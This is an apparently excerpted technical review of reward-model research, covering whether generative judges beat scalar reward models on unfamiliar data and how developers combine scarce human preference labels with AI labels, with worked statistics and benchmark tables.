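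*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark's successor, uses new human prompts instead of ones recycled from other evaluations, and models scored about 20 points lower on it on average. The new version is harder by design, so the drop does not prove that earlier models had seen the old prompts. Still, a score of 82% on the first version is weak evidence of how reliable a judge would be on new requests.

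All of these results come from one starting model with 8 billion parameters. Mahan and colleagues did not train a policy on the judges' verdicts, and they left over-optimization against generative reward models to future work. Their experiments therefore measure how well the judges rank existing answers, including answers from unfamiliar sources, but not how well they rank answers from a policy trained to score highly with them.

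## Has the out-of-distribution advantage held up in later tests?

The advantage has held up in part, but it looks smaller than the 2024 abstract suggested. In the most closely matched later comparison, a plain generative judge beat a scalar reward model by about three points on a harder benchmark. Judges with larger leads also had extra training data, repeated votes or more computation. Among small models from different teams, scalar models still score higher on average. Most later studies also used broad mixtures of training data, so they don't reproduce the narrow training behind the 45% figure.

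### What the newer benchmarks count as hard

RM-Bench, from late 2024, tests reward models on pairs of answers in chat, mathematics, code and safety. In most pairs, the same model wrote both answers, and the worse one contains a small error. Each answer comes in three styles: short, long, and long with headings and lists. Pairing every style of the better answer with every style of the worse one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, the styles match in the normal ones, and the worse answer has the more elaborate style in the hard ones. A reward model that favours long, formatted answers will do well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones.

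JudgeBench, also from 2024, uses difficult questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each question comes with a correct and an incorrect answer, both sampled from the same strong model. The answers tend to look alike, so a judge often has to work out the solution itself. GPT-4o averages only about 60% accuracy as a zero-shot judge.

RewardBench 2 uses new human prompts, and the reward model usually has to pick the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% expected with two. One section instead tests whether the model gives similar scores to several equally correct answers.

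Of the three benchmarks, only RewardBench 2 was designed to use new prompts. The other two are hard because of how they pair answers, and whether they are also out-of-distribution depends on the reward model's training data. A model trained on a million varied pairs may have seen examples similar to most of RM-Bench and still get many of its comparisons wrong.

### A ten-point gain and its parts

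Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) report in *GRAM-R²* that their reasoning judge beats a scalar reward model by 10.1 points on RM-Bench. Both models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The team also trained a plain generative model, whose basic form gives only a verdict, on the same labelled pairs as the scalar model. GRAM-R² received more training, with written rationales, self-training on 1.5 million unlabelled examples, and a final round on human-annotated comparisons. The team then repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

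| Model | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B scalar | 70.2% | 78.3% | 70.1% | 85.4% | 76.0% |
| 8B plain generative | 74.8% | 81.1% | 72.5% | 88.6% | 79.2% |
| 8B GRAM-R², one judgment | 76.0% | 89.8% | 80.6% | 96.2% | 85.7% |
| 8B GRAM-R², 16 votes | 76.3% | 90.4% | 81.2% | 96.4% | 86.1% |
| 3B scalar | 70.5% | 70.6% | 65.5% | 95.7% | 75.6% |
| 3B plain generative | 72.3% | 72.1% | 68.2% | 95.9% | 77.1% |
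| 3B GRAM-R², one judgment | 74.4% | 88.8% | 76.6% | 95.5% | 83.8% |

The 10.1 points include voting, which adds only 0.4. The plain generative model gains 3.2 points over the scalar one at 8 billion parameters and 1.5 at 3 billion. These gains are the cleanest estimates of what the generative format contributes, because the two models share a starting model and labels, and neither needs to write a rationale. They are a little below the direct judge's lead of about four points over the estimated Bradley-Terry score in 2024.

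The remaining 6.5 points at 8 billion parameters come from the rationales and the additional data, and the comparison can't separate their effects. In chat, the plain generative model achieves most of the gain (4.6 of 5.8 points without voting). In mathematics and code, it achieves only about a quarter of the gain, which suggests that reasoning helps most when a judge can check an answer step by step.

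On the safety section, both 8B baselines scored unexpectedly far below their 3B counterparts, which had the same labels and scored about 96%. Something may have gone wrong in training the larger baselines, but even without the safety section, GRAM-R² with a single judgment leads the 8B scalar model by 9.3 points.

A separate 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rationales after seeing the correct label, much as in the post-rationalization that damaged Mahan and colleagues' judge on unfamiliar data. Wang, Mu and colleagues sampled several explanations for each pair and kept the one most specific to it. They measured this by comparing how probable the explanation was when the model could see the pair and label with how probable it was without them. Stock phrases score badly because they are fairly probable in either case. This filter, the larger amount of data or gentler training may explain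 why rationales written by another model worked here, so Mahan and colleagues' 2024 result doesn't rule them out in general.

### Predicting success on less familiar problems

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how a generative model's advantage changes as the test problems become less familiar. Their model is a critic, the baseline-estimating network that GRPO leaves out. Given a problem and a partly written solution, it estimates how likely the policy is to reach the right answer, rather than predicting preferences.

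An ordinary critic produces this estimate through a scalar head. The generative critic reasons in writing, then gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which becomes a probability v between 0 and 1. Once the policy has finished, the critic earns

1 − (r − v)²

where r is 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. This reward favours honest estimates. If the policy succeeds from a given point 30% of the time, a prediction of 0.3 has an average squared error of 0.21, while a prediction of 0.5 has an average of 0.25.

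The team trained both critics on mathematics problems from a collection called DeepScaleR, then compared their estimates with the policy's actual success rates:

| Test problems | Shift, as the team graded it | Error, scalar critic | Error, generative critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| Math500 (easier mathematics) | Mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
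| AIME24 (harder mathematics) | Moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA (science) | High | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The generative critic's advantage is larger on every unfamiliar set than on familiar problems, although it doesn't grow at every step. The percentages exaggerate this pattern somewhat, because the scalar critic did not collapse under shift and its error was lower on AIME24 and GPQA than on familiar problems. In absolute terms, the generative critic reduced the error by 0.0135 on familiar problems and by at least twice as much on each unfamiliar set. Errors are also not directly comparable across sets, because a critic can achieve a low error by always predicting failure if the policy nearly always fails. AIME24 is also a mild shift, since DeepScaleR includes problems from earlier years of the same competition.

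The two critics came from the same family of pretrained models and learned to predict the same policy's success, but the generative critic also trained first on reasoning written by GPT-5, and its prompt gave the policy's size and recent success rate. Removing that information from the prompt raised its error from 0.051 to 0.058, which would cancel about half of its advantage on familiar problems if the figures from the two experiments are comparable. Training with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as standard PPO.

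Another test by Shan and colleagues comes closer to judging preferences. The critics had to pick the most promising of several next steps in a solution. With two candidates, the generative critic picked the best one 71.1% of the time and the scalar critic 60.4%. With eight candidates, the rates were 33.2% and 20.4%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

Still, predicting success is a different skill from recognising a good answer. GPT-5 had an error of 0.129 on familiar problems, more than twice that of the trained 8-billion-parameter critic. It could presumably solve many of the problems itself, but it hadn't been trained to predict which ones this particular policy could solve. An advantage at this task makes a similar advantage in preference judging more plausible, but doesn't demonstrate it.

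### Why size changes the comparison

Shan and colleagues also varied the critics' size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and trained each version ten times. The scalar critics had similar errors at every size, and results varied widely between runs. Errors fell steadily as the generative critics got larger.

They suggest that one reason is how much computation each design can do. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and a scalar critic must produce its estimate in a single pass, however difficult the problem is. A generative critic can write down intermediate results and build on them, so it can perform a longer chain of steps. Theoretical work supports this distinction by showing that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, some value functions need more sequential steps than a single pass can provide, and adding parameters does not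 remove that limit. The argument assumes that the reasoning chain can be as long as the problem requires, but real critics write within a limited number of tokens.

Preference models show a similar pattern, though the evidence is less controlled. In a January 2026 paper on human critiques, Wang and colleagues tested many reward models on seven benchmarks. RM-NLHF is their own reasoning judge.

| Model | Type | Parameters | Average of seven benchmarks | RewardBench 2 |
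|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | Scalar | 8B | 68.7% | 79.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1 | Scalar | 70B | 71.8% | 80.7% |
| RM-R1 | Generative | 7B | 57.6% | 46.8% |
| RM-R1 | Generative | 32B | 70.4% | 72.6% |
| RM-NLHF | Generative | 7B | 63.4% | 57.6% |
| RM-NLHF | Generative | 32B | 73.0% | 78.7% |

The paper prints an average of 64.8% for the smaller RM-NLHF model, but its seven scores average 63.4%.

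At 7 or 8 billion parameters, the scalar model is clearly better, even though it writes no reasoning. The larger RM-NLHF judge has the highest average in the table, with fewer than half the parameters of the larger scalar model, but on RewardBench 2 it scores slightly below the 8-billion-parameter scalar model. Wang and colleagues conclude that generative reward models improve more with size than scalar models do.

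The rows differ in starting model, training data and computation, so they cannot establish that conclusion. The small generative judges started from a distilled Qwen model that scored 52.1% as a zero-shot judge, while a similar Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 57.6%. A different starting point might therefore have removed much of the small judges' deficit.

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.7% before training, almost 15 points more than the small one. RM-NLHF's training then added 11.3 points to the small model and 6.3 to the large one. The large model's advantage therefore came mostly from pretraining rather than more effective judge training, which fits the idea that a generative judge relies on the abilities of its underlying language model. For developers with access to much larger models, the case for generative judges may be stronger than these experiments suggest.

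### Training on some subjects and judging others

If a reasoning judge learned general skills of judgment, training it on mathematics and code should also help it judge conversation. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, published this month, provide a test, though without a scalar model for comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter judge with GRPO, adding one subject at a time, and measured its accuracy on three parts of the original RewardBench:

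| Training data | Math | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Mathematics | 96.4% | 91.6% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics and code | 94.0% | 93.4% | 68.0% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 92.6% | 93.8% | 82.2% |

Training on mathematics alone also improved the judge on code, a related subject, but made it slightly worse on safety. Only safety data raised the safety score. STaR-DPO, trained only on reasoning problems, showed much the same pattern in 2024.

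The team then used the chat section of RM-Bench to test the judge trained on all three subjects, counting only comparisons in which both answers have the same style. The judge scored 58.1%, while the model it started from scored 59.4%. The section has only 129 prompts, each with three such comparisons, so the scores correspond to 225 and 230 correct verdicts out of 387, a difference too small to show that training harmed the judge. The chat scores show no sign of improvement either, whereas the same training raised the judge's average on RM-Bench's safety, mathematics and code sections from 72.5% to 78.7%.

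Su and colleagues attribute part of the problem to conflicts between subjects during training, and their method avoids some of these conflicts. They first train a specialist judge for each subject. A student judge then writes its own judgments, and the probability that the relevant specialist assigns to each token serves as a training signal. This gives the student much more information than a single reward for the verdict.

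The student's average on the three RM-Bench subjects rose to 81.3%, but in chat it reached only 61.0%, just six more correct verdicts than the starting model. On another benchmark's creative-writing tasks, it beat the mixed-subject judge by 5.3 points at choosing the best of several answers but lost by 2.8 points at comparing pairs. Better training on the familiar subjects therefore did not consistently improve results on unfamiliar ones.

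### Do sound reasons explain the gains?

Wang and colleagues found that many correct verdicts were based on flawed critiques, which gives reason for doubt. In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, the judge chose the right answer for its clearer structure and wrote that both answers were factually correct. A human critic had preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

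The rates they measured, 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for one RM-R1 model, are roughly what guessing would produce when there are only two options. Suppose a judge either finds the real reason for a preference or guesses. Half of its guesses will be right, so for every wrong verdict there will be one lucky correct verdict. If its accuracy is a, lucky guesses make up

(1 − a) / a

of its correct verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on about 82% of the HelpSteer3 pairs, which gives 22%. For the smaller RM-R1 model in the paper's main results, with an accuracy of 65%, the formula gives 54%. The measured rates are not far away. Real judges also make confident mistakes and notice minor but genuine flaws, so the match doesn't prove that they guess. It does show why checking the verdict alone reveals so little about the reasoning. In a mathematics problem with 100 equally likely answers, there would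 be only one lucky guess for every 99 wrong ones.

To reward the reasons as well, Wang and colleagues needed an automatic way to decide whether a critique is sound. They tested several methods on 49 critiques that they had checked by hand. GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when it assessed each critique directly, which is no better than guessing, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique of the same pair. Each critique changes the score by two percentage points, but the gap is too large to be an accident. The team therefore based its bonus on overlap with a human critique.

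In a preliminary experiment, the judge did worse when only pairs with a human critique received the bonus than when no pairs did, perhaps because identical work earned different rewards. A second model, called MetaRM, supplies the missing bonuses. It is a scalar model that reads the request, both answers and the judge's critique.

Like other reward models, MetaRM is affected by response shift, and its accuracy gradually declined during training when the team left it unchanged. Updating it at every step, before using its predictions, kept it accurate. On the benchmarks in the preliminary experiment, the updated version worked about as well as using human critiques for every pair, though the team warns that this might not hold out of distribution.

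The main experiment compared two 7-billion-parameter judges with the same starting model, data and training settings. One received rewards only for its verdicts, while the other could also earn the bonus for its critiques. The comparison is well matched except that the bonus made each training step take 26% longer. The second judge did better on all seven benchmarks, by 1.9 points on average when the printed scores are averaged correctly. The gain was 2.6 points on HelpSteer3, where the human critiques came from, and about 1.7 on the other six.

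Better reasons thus seem to improve verdicts on unfamiliar data, though modestly. The judge with verdict-only rewards already scored four points higher than RM-R1 of the same size, so other differences in training mattered more than the critiques did. The wording of the critiques changed more than the accuracy of the verdicts. Across the HelpSteer3 test pairs, the verdict-only judge used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs and relied on words such as "comprehensive" and "clear". The other judge used 4,436 and more often called an answer "incorrect" or "unusable". That difference may matter more than two points of accuracy to someone who reads critiques to find out what is wrong with an answer.

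### Do the benchmarks measure shift at all?

A fixed benchmark becomes less informative as developers train on similar data and choose the models that score well on it. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, look for new test cases on which two reward models strongly disagree.

They took 1,000 prompts from a pool built from six language-model benchmarks. To make it less likely that the reward models had already seen the prompts, they had rewritten them into more varied and complex versions. For each prompt, they then collected answers from five language models, drawn at random from a pool of 20. Each reward model scored every answer, and the team rescaled its scores to run from 0 to 1. For reward models A and B and answers y₁ and y₂, the disagreement is

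| [ s_A(y₁) − s_A(y₂) ] − [ s_B(y₁) − s_B(y₂) ] |

where s is the rescaled score and the outer bars mean that the sign doesn't matter. If A scores the two answers 0.9 and 0.3 while B scores them 0.4 and 0.7, the disagreement is 0.9. The team kept the ten largest disagreements for each of the 45 possible pairings of ten reward models, 450 cases in all. Claude Sonnet 4 decided which answer was better, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the results into a ranking.

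The ranking differed substantially from that of RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B dropped the most from its RewardBench 2 position, finishing last and agreeing with Claude in 24.9% of its cases. An older 27-billion-parameter model from the same developer came first with 91.6%. These scores cover only cases where two models chose different answers. One of the two must be right and the other wrong, so the average across all ten models is about 50% by design. A model with a low score may still be right on most pairs where the models agree.

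The rescaling could also affect which model wins. If a reward model gives one answer an extreme score, rescaling squeezes that model's other scores closer together. The largest disagreements will then tend to be cases where the opposing model scores two answers far apart and this one scores them close together, which may favour the opponent. The ranking was stable when the team drew new prompts and answers, but that doesn't rule out a consistent bias of this kind.

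All ten contestants are scalar models, so the competition cannot show whether generative models do better on unfamiliar data. But the referee is a zero-shot judge, so the method depends on such a judge being reliable on unfamiliar pairs. Luo and colleagues checked this on 200 of the disputed cases. Claude agreed with the majority of three language-processing researchers 94.5% of the time, and two other AI judges agreed with them at least 92.5% of the time. This is good evidence for zero-shot judges on new prompts, although some of the disputes were matters of taste. In one, both answers explained that lemmings don't jump off cliffs in groups, and Claude preferred the more detailed one.

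In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) altered pairs from an existing benchmark, RM-Bench, in ten ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better. Five change the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link. The other five change the answers, for example by translating them or replacing words with synonyms.

Their test measures confidence, the Bradley-Terry probability that a reward model gives to the better answer, so it can detect a weakness before the model changes which answer it prefers. For each pair, they calculate how much the confidence drops after the change. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops. For example, an average drop of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.10 gives an effect size of 0.4. To check whether a drop could be due to chance, they repeatedly flip the signs of the individual drops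 at random and count how often the result is at least as large as the one they observed.

They tested 26 reward models. On the chat section, 22 showed a statistically significant loss of confidence after at least one kind of change to the answers, and 15 of these also did so after a change to the prompt. (The paper's text gives 21 as the number that failed on both, but its detailed results mark only 15.) Translation and synonyms caused the most trouble. The models were much steadier on mathematics and code. The two Skywork models from the competition again differed widely. The 27-billion-parameter one had no significant loss in chat, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B lost confidence after six of the ten changes. The latter does well on RewardBench 2, but two quite different tests now raise doubts about it.

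Three of the 26 models are generative, all of them zero-shot judges, and two have at least 70 billion parameters. The third, Qwen3-8B, allows a closer comparison, because one of the scalar models uses Qwen3-8B as its starting point:

| Change to the answers | Effect on Qwen3-8B as zero-shot judge | Effect on the scalar model built from it |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Translation | 0.14 | 0.44 |
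| Longer version | 0.21 | Confidence rose |
| Markdown formatting | 0.17 | Confidence rose |

The zero-shot judge handled changes of wording and language better than the scalar model, but was more easily misled by length and formatting. Only the scalar model had been trained on preference labels, so the difference may come more from that training than from the scalar head. The tests also included no trained reasoning judges, the kind of model for which Mahan and colleagues claimed an advantage.

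### What "unseen" means for a pretrained judge

Even if a benchmark's pairs are out-of-distribution for the preference training, the underlying language model may already have been trained on the same material. Its training data includes a large part of the public internet, where many benchmark questions appear with their answers. Instruction-following models have usually had preference training as well. Mahan and colleagues trained their judges on UltraFeedback or UltraInteract, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which its developers had already trained on their own preference data.

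Giving both kinds of reward model the same starting point makes the comparison fairer, but it may not cancel the effect of memorized answers. A generative judge can write out a memorized answer and check both candidates against it, while a scalar model has to use the same memory in a single pass. Part of the generative advantage on public benchmarks may therefore come from better recall. That helps a developer whose users ask well-known questions, but it matters much less for confidential documents or newly written programs.

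Preference data can also overlap with the test questions. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, every model that Wang, Mu and colleagues trained on their labels scored between 86% and 94%, including a scalar model with only 3 billion parameters. None of the other models in their comparison exceeded 80%, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 59%. A small scalar model is very unlikely to contain so much more knowledge than DeepSeek-R1, so the labelled data probably overlapped with the test questions or contained some clue to the better answer.

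The scalar and generative models shared those labels, so the problem inflates their scores more than it inflates the gap between them. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the scalar version averages 69.8% on JudgeBench's other three sections, the plain generative one 72.2%, and GRAM-R² with one judgment 77.7%. The three rank in the same order on RM-Bench.

Researchers have tried to limit such overlap in two ways. Wang and colleagues used release dates to select benchmarks that the starting models were unlikely to have trained on. But a recent benchmark can still contain older questions, and the preference data may have drawn on the same sources. Luo and colleagues rewrote their prompts and collected fresh answers, which prevents a model from matching an exact pair from its training data. However, a judge that has memorised the fact behind a question can still identify a reworded correct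 answer.

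## How can a few human labels be combined with many AI labels?

A judge trained on thousands of human labels can cheaply label millions more pairs. Adding AI labels averages out the judge's random mistakes but not its biases, so developers have to use their scarce human labels where the labels can expose or outweigh those biases.

### Correcting an average

The problem is easiest when the goal is a single number. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer a new policy's answers to an old one's. An AI labeler compares 10,000 pairs of answers and picks the new policy 62% of the time. On another 500 pairs, which both people and the AI have labelled, people pick the new policy 55% of the time and the AI 61%. The AI is 6 points too generous on these pairs, so the developer subtracts 6 points from the result for the large sample:

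62% − (61% − 55%) = 56%

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, work out this correction and its margin of error. Let n be the number of pairs with both labels and N the number with only an AI label. The 95% margin is

± 1.96 · √( var(f − Y) / n + var(f) / N )

where f is the AI's label and Y the human one, each counting as 1 for the new policy and 0 for the old. The AI labels alone would give 62% with a margin of about 1 point, which is precise and probably wrong. The 500 human labels alone give 55% with a margin of 4.4 points.

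The AI labels help more when the AI agrees with people on more of the individual pairs. At 90% agreement, the corrected estimate has a margin of 2.9 points, about the same as 1,100 human labels would give. At 80%, the margin is 4.0 points. Below about 76%, it is wider than with the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues' AI labeler was above that threshold on summaries but below it, at 69%, on helpful dialogue.

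A later version, *PPI++* (2023), avoids this by automatically choosing how much to rely on the AI labels. In the example, the estimate becomes 55 + λ · (62 − 61), where λ = 0 ignores the AI labels and λ = 1 gives the original correction. At 69% agreement, the best λ is about 0.36 and the margin is 4.1 points. The 10,000 AI labels then narrow the margin as much as about 75 extra human labels would.

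The correction assumes that the 500 pairs come from the same distribution as the 10,000. Suppose the 500 are all everyday chat, while half of the 10,000 concern code, where the AI's figure is 14 points too high. The AI's average error on the large sample is then 10 points and the true figure is 52%, but the calculation still gives 56%, and the margin of error doesn't account for the difference. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some kinds of distribution shift, but a developer would first have to know that the data had shifted.

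The basic method also assumes that the labeler was not trained on the 500 pairs. A generative reward model trained on those labels would make unusually few mistakes on them, so its bias would look too small. The developer could reserve some human labels for training and use the rest for the correction. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) proposed an alternative that makes fuller use of the labels and found it consistently more powerful than splitting them.

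All this corrects an estimate, not a training set. At 80% agreement, people would reverse about 2,000 of the 10,000 AI labels, and knowing the average error doesn't show which ones. The same subtraction can in principle be applied to a training loss:

L = L_AI(large set) + [ L_human(small set) − L_AI(small set) ]

Angelopoulos and colleagues' guarantees cover convex problems such as logistic regression. Training only the scalar head of a Bradley-Terry model is convex, but training the whole network is not. Developers of reward models have mostly tried instead to decide which labels to trust.

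### Dividing the work by subject

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) uses human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. People judge which answers are more helpful, and a model uses a short list of written principles to judge which are less harmful. The method uses no human labels for harm, so the principles are the main human input on it.

One of their reasons was that a developer who changes the objective can rewrite the principles, which is faster than collecting new labels. They also wanted rules that people can inspect and an assistant that explains its objections to a harmful request instead of evading it.

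Lee and colleagues' experiment supports this division of labour, since AI labels produced a more harmless policy than human labels did. But the experiment used familiar kinds of prompt and trained separate policies for helpfulness and harmlessness, so it doesn't show what happens when the two sets of labels conflict, as they might on a question about the safe dose of a medicine.

The split also leaves the developer with no human labels on harm, so the developer cannot use the subtraction above to measure the AI's bias on that subject.

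### Sending the doubtful pairs to people

Many pairs are easy, and people add little by labelling them. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) sends people only the pairs that an AI has probably mislabelled. It finds these pairs using the errors a reward model makes on its own training data.

A general-purpose model, usually GPT-4o, first labels every pair. The team trains a scalar reward model on these labels, then scores the same pairs and computes

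Δ = r(answer the AI preferred) − r(answer the AI rejected)

A large positive Δ means the label fits the patterns the reward model learned from the rest of the data. A Δ near zero or below means the reward model could not reproduce the label even after training on it, so the label is suspect.

Sorted from highest to lowest, the Δ values form a curve that drops steeply, levels off and drops steeply again. The team uses the two bends to divide the data. If the first bend is at Δ = 3, they trust the AI labels on pairs above 3 and reverse those on pairs below −3, both without human review. People start labelling at −3, where the AI labels on the remaining pairs are most often wrong.

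The team trains the next reward model on the human labels and the more reliable AI labels, leaving out AI labels near the second bend. They repeat each human label, four times in most of their tests, so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh the human ones. They then rank the pairs again with the new reward model and send another batch to people to label. They run this loop on a random quarter of the data and use the final reward model to label the rest.

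On HH-RLHF, a collection of helpful and harmless dialogues, accuracy on held-out human labels rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. People labelled 6% of all the dialogue pairs and 7% of all the summary pairs, which is about a quarter of the pairs in the part of the data where the loop ran. Human labels on targeted pairs added 15.9 times as much accuracy per label as those on randomly chosen pairs for dialogue, and 5.3 times as much for summaries.

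Repetition and trimming mattered as much as the human labels. After five rounds on dialogue, the full method rose from 75.0% to 87.7%. It reached only 75.7% without human labels, and only 75.8% with human labels but no repetition or trimming.

These tests use human labels but familiar data, and the scores are surprisingly high. If two people agree on a fraction a of pairs, a model that always predicts the majority choice can match one person's label at most (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2 of the time. Even 77% agreement, the top of the range reported earlier for summaries, would limit such a model to about 87%. The labels in this test were therefore probably more consistent than ordinary people's choices, and scores would likely be lower for a developer with noisier labelers.

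Xu and colleagues also trained policies with DPO on the resulting labels. On dialogue, the policy beat the fine-tuned model 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a policy trained on human labels alone and 49.2% for one trained on GPT-4o's labels. They attribute the improvement over human labels to removing noisy labels. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons, which may have favored labels that came partly from a model.

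The method is poor at catching errors that the AI makes consistently. If GPT-4o always prefers the longer answer, the reward model learns to reward length, and the mislabelled pairs get a high Δ. These pairs then look like the easiest in the dataset, so they are not sent to people for labelling. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a sample of the trusted pairs, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. In a collection of 100,000 pairs, that is under 100 labels, enough to reveal a gross misunderstanding but not a moderate bias.

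### Extending a verified seed

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025) started with 40 million existing preference pairs of mixed quality from more than 40 public sources. They kept 26 million and used them to train scalar reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had uneven results in the previous section. Generative judges did most of the labelling, although the final models are scalar.

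The first stage ran for eight rounds. Annotators verified a set of "gold" labels, with search engines and other language models to help them, but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models produced a larger set of "silver" labels. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and looked for unverified pairs that resembled those it found difficult. If the model gave the human-preferred answer a probability p, the number of similar pairs to fetch was

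k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise 8(1 − p), rounded up.

Thus, four new pairs were added for each gold pair with p = 0.6, and one for each gold pair with p = 0.9. Several language models then voted on each new pair. Their prompts included up to eight similar gold pairs with human labels as examples, so the models needed no training.

The second stage used no new human labels. The team trained another reward model on the gold labels alone and used it to check the remaining pairs. One of their filters kept a pair only if its original label agreed with this gold model and with either the best reward model from the first stage or the language-model judges.

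To test the labelling methods, the team used each of them to label the gold pairs again and measured agreement with the verified labels:

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

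Combining people and models did better than using either alone, but the comparison favours the combination. The gold labels came from people who used language models and followed the team's guidelines, so a similar method will tend to agree with those labels.

Human guidance also improved the reward models. On an early version of the data, eight rounds of filtering by language models and a reward model raised the average benchmark score from 72.2% with the original labels to 74.2%. Filtering with human guidance raised it to 79.0%, or to 83.0% when the team also reversed the labels it judged wrong.

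Most of the benefit of human labels came from how the annotators worked. In a smaller experiment, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. With a description of the task and guidelines for the specific pair, they raised it by 1.1 points, and when they could also use search engines and language models, by 3.2 points. The most helpful labels were therefore judgments that annotators had checked, partly with language models.

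The 8-billion-parameter model agreed with human preferences on 81.2% of an internal held-out set, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. On a benchmark drawn from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two models, it agreed with 77.3% of the human votes, while GPT-4o agreed with 67.7%. The Chatbot Arena result is better evidence about ordinary taste than most benchmarks provide, because the voters had not worked under the team's guidelines.

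Verifying and filtering public data at scale raised the model's scores on many benchmarks, but its two poor results in the previous section show that it is still unreliable under some kinds of distribution shift.

### Self-training on unlabelled pairs

GRAM-R² gets most of its human guidance from written feedback. Wang, Mu and colleagues trained a separate model to explain why a given label is right, using 40,500 examples from HelpSteer3 in which people had explained their judgments. They then used that model to generate rationales for a million labelled pairs, and trained the judge on the pairs and their rationales.

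Three rounds of self-training followed. In each round, the team:

1. took about 750,000 unlabelled pairs based on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites;
2. had the judge label each pair several times and took the majority vote;
3. discarded overlong or malformed examples and kept the 500,000 labels in which the judge was most confident;
4. had the explaining model write four rationales per label and kept one, using the specificity filter described earlier;
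5. added these examples to the earlier data and retrained the judge.

Finally, they trained the judge directly on the human-explained examples from HelpSteer3.

STaR keeps a rationale only if its verdict matches a known label. The unlabelled pairs have no known label, so this method keeps the labels the judge is most confident about. Suppose the judge is right on 80% of the unlabelled pairs and on 88% of those it is most confident about. The 500,000 labels it keeps then include 60,000 errors. The explaining model treats each wrong label as correct and writes a rationale for it. The specificity filter doesn't solve this, because a specific rationale can still be false.

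Self-training drops doubtful pairs, while RLTHF does almost the reverse and sends people the pairs that fit the labels worst. Self-training therefore adds many examples but little information about the cases where human judgment would help most. The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench rose mainly over the first 1.5 million training examples, labelled and unlabelled combined, and more slowly after that.

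The strongest evidence that the method saves human labels comes from adapting the judge to a new task. After training on 1,000 human-labelled science and mathematics examples from HelpSteer3, GRAM-R² was 17.1 points more accurate on held-out examples than an ordinary language model trained as a judge on the same 1,000. Humans also labelled the test examples, but this was not a test on unfamiliar data, because the model that wrote the explanations had learned from HelpSteer3's feedback. The pairs in RM-Bench and JudgeBench are less familiar, but they mostly test correctness.

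### Asking people for reasons

A preference label records only which answer was preferred, while written feedback can describe what was wrong with each. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 project collected both. *RM-NLHF* and its MetaRM, discussed earlier, used such written feedback to reward a judge's critiques. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) turn the feedback into principles that an answer either satisfies or does not.

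The team started with 40,821 examples, each with a prompt, two answers and up to three pieces of written feedback per answer. More than 7,000 people in over 80 regions had contributed. If an annotator wrote that some code lacked comments, the team wanted to turn that into the principle "includes inline comments" with the verdict "no".

DeepSeek-V3 extracted the principles and had to cite the words in the feedback that supported each one. The team removed verdicts of "partially" and principles whose citation did not match the feedback. They then kept a principle only if each of the other annotators had expressed a similar one. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, and merging those with the same meaning left 33,000. Three volunteers checked 126 of the extractions, and a majority agreed with 88.9% of them.

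The team trained two models to answer "Yes" or "No" when given a prompt, one answer and one principle. The reward is

r = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

One model replies at once. The team calls it scalar because it needs only a single token, but it has no scalar head and works as a direct judge of one answer. The other is a reasoning judge, trained with GRPO from a smaller model. For comparison, the team used a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers:

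| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5% | 68.9% | 89.5% |
| Direct judge | 83.6% | 76.3% | 91.6% |
| Direct judge, always asked about accuracy | 81.9% | 70.9% | – |
| Reasoning judge | 86.2% | 81.4% | 83.8% |

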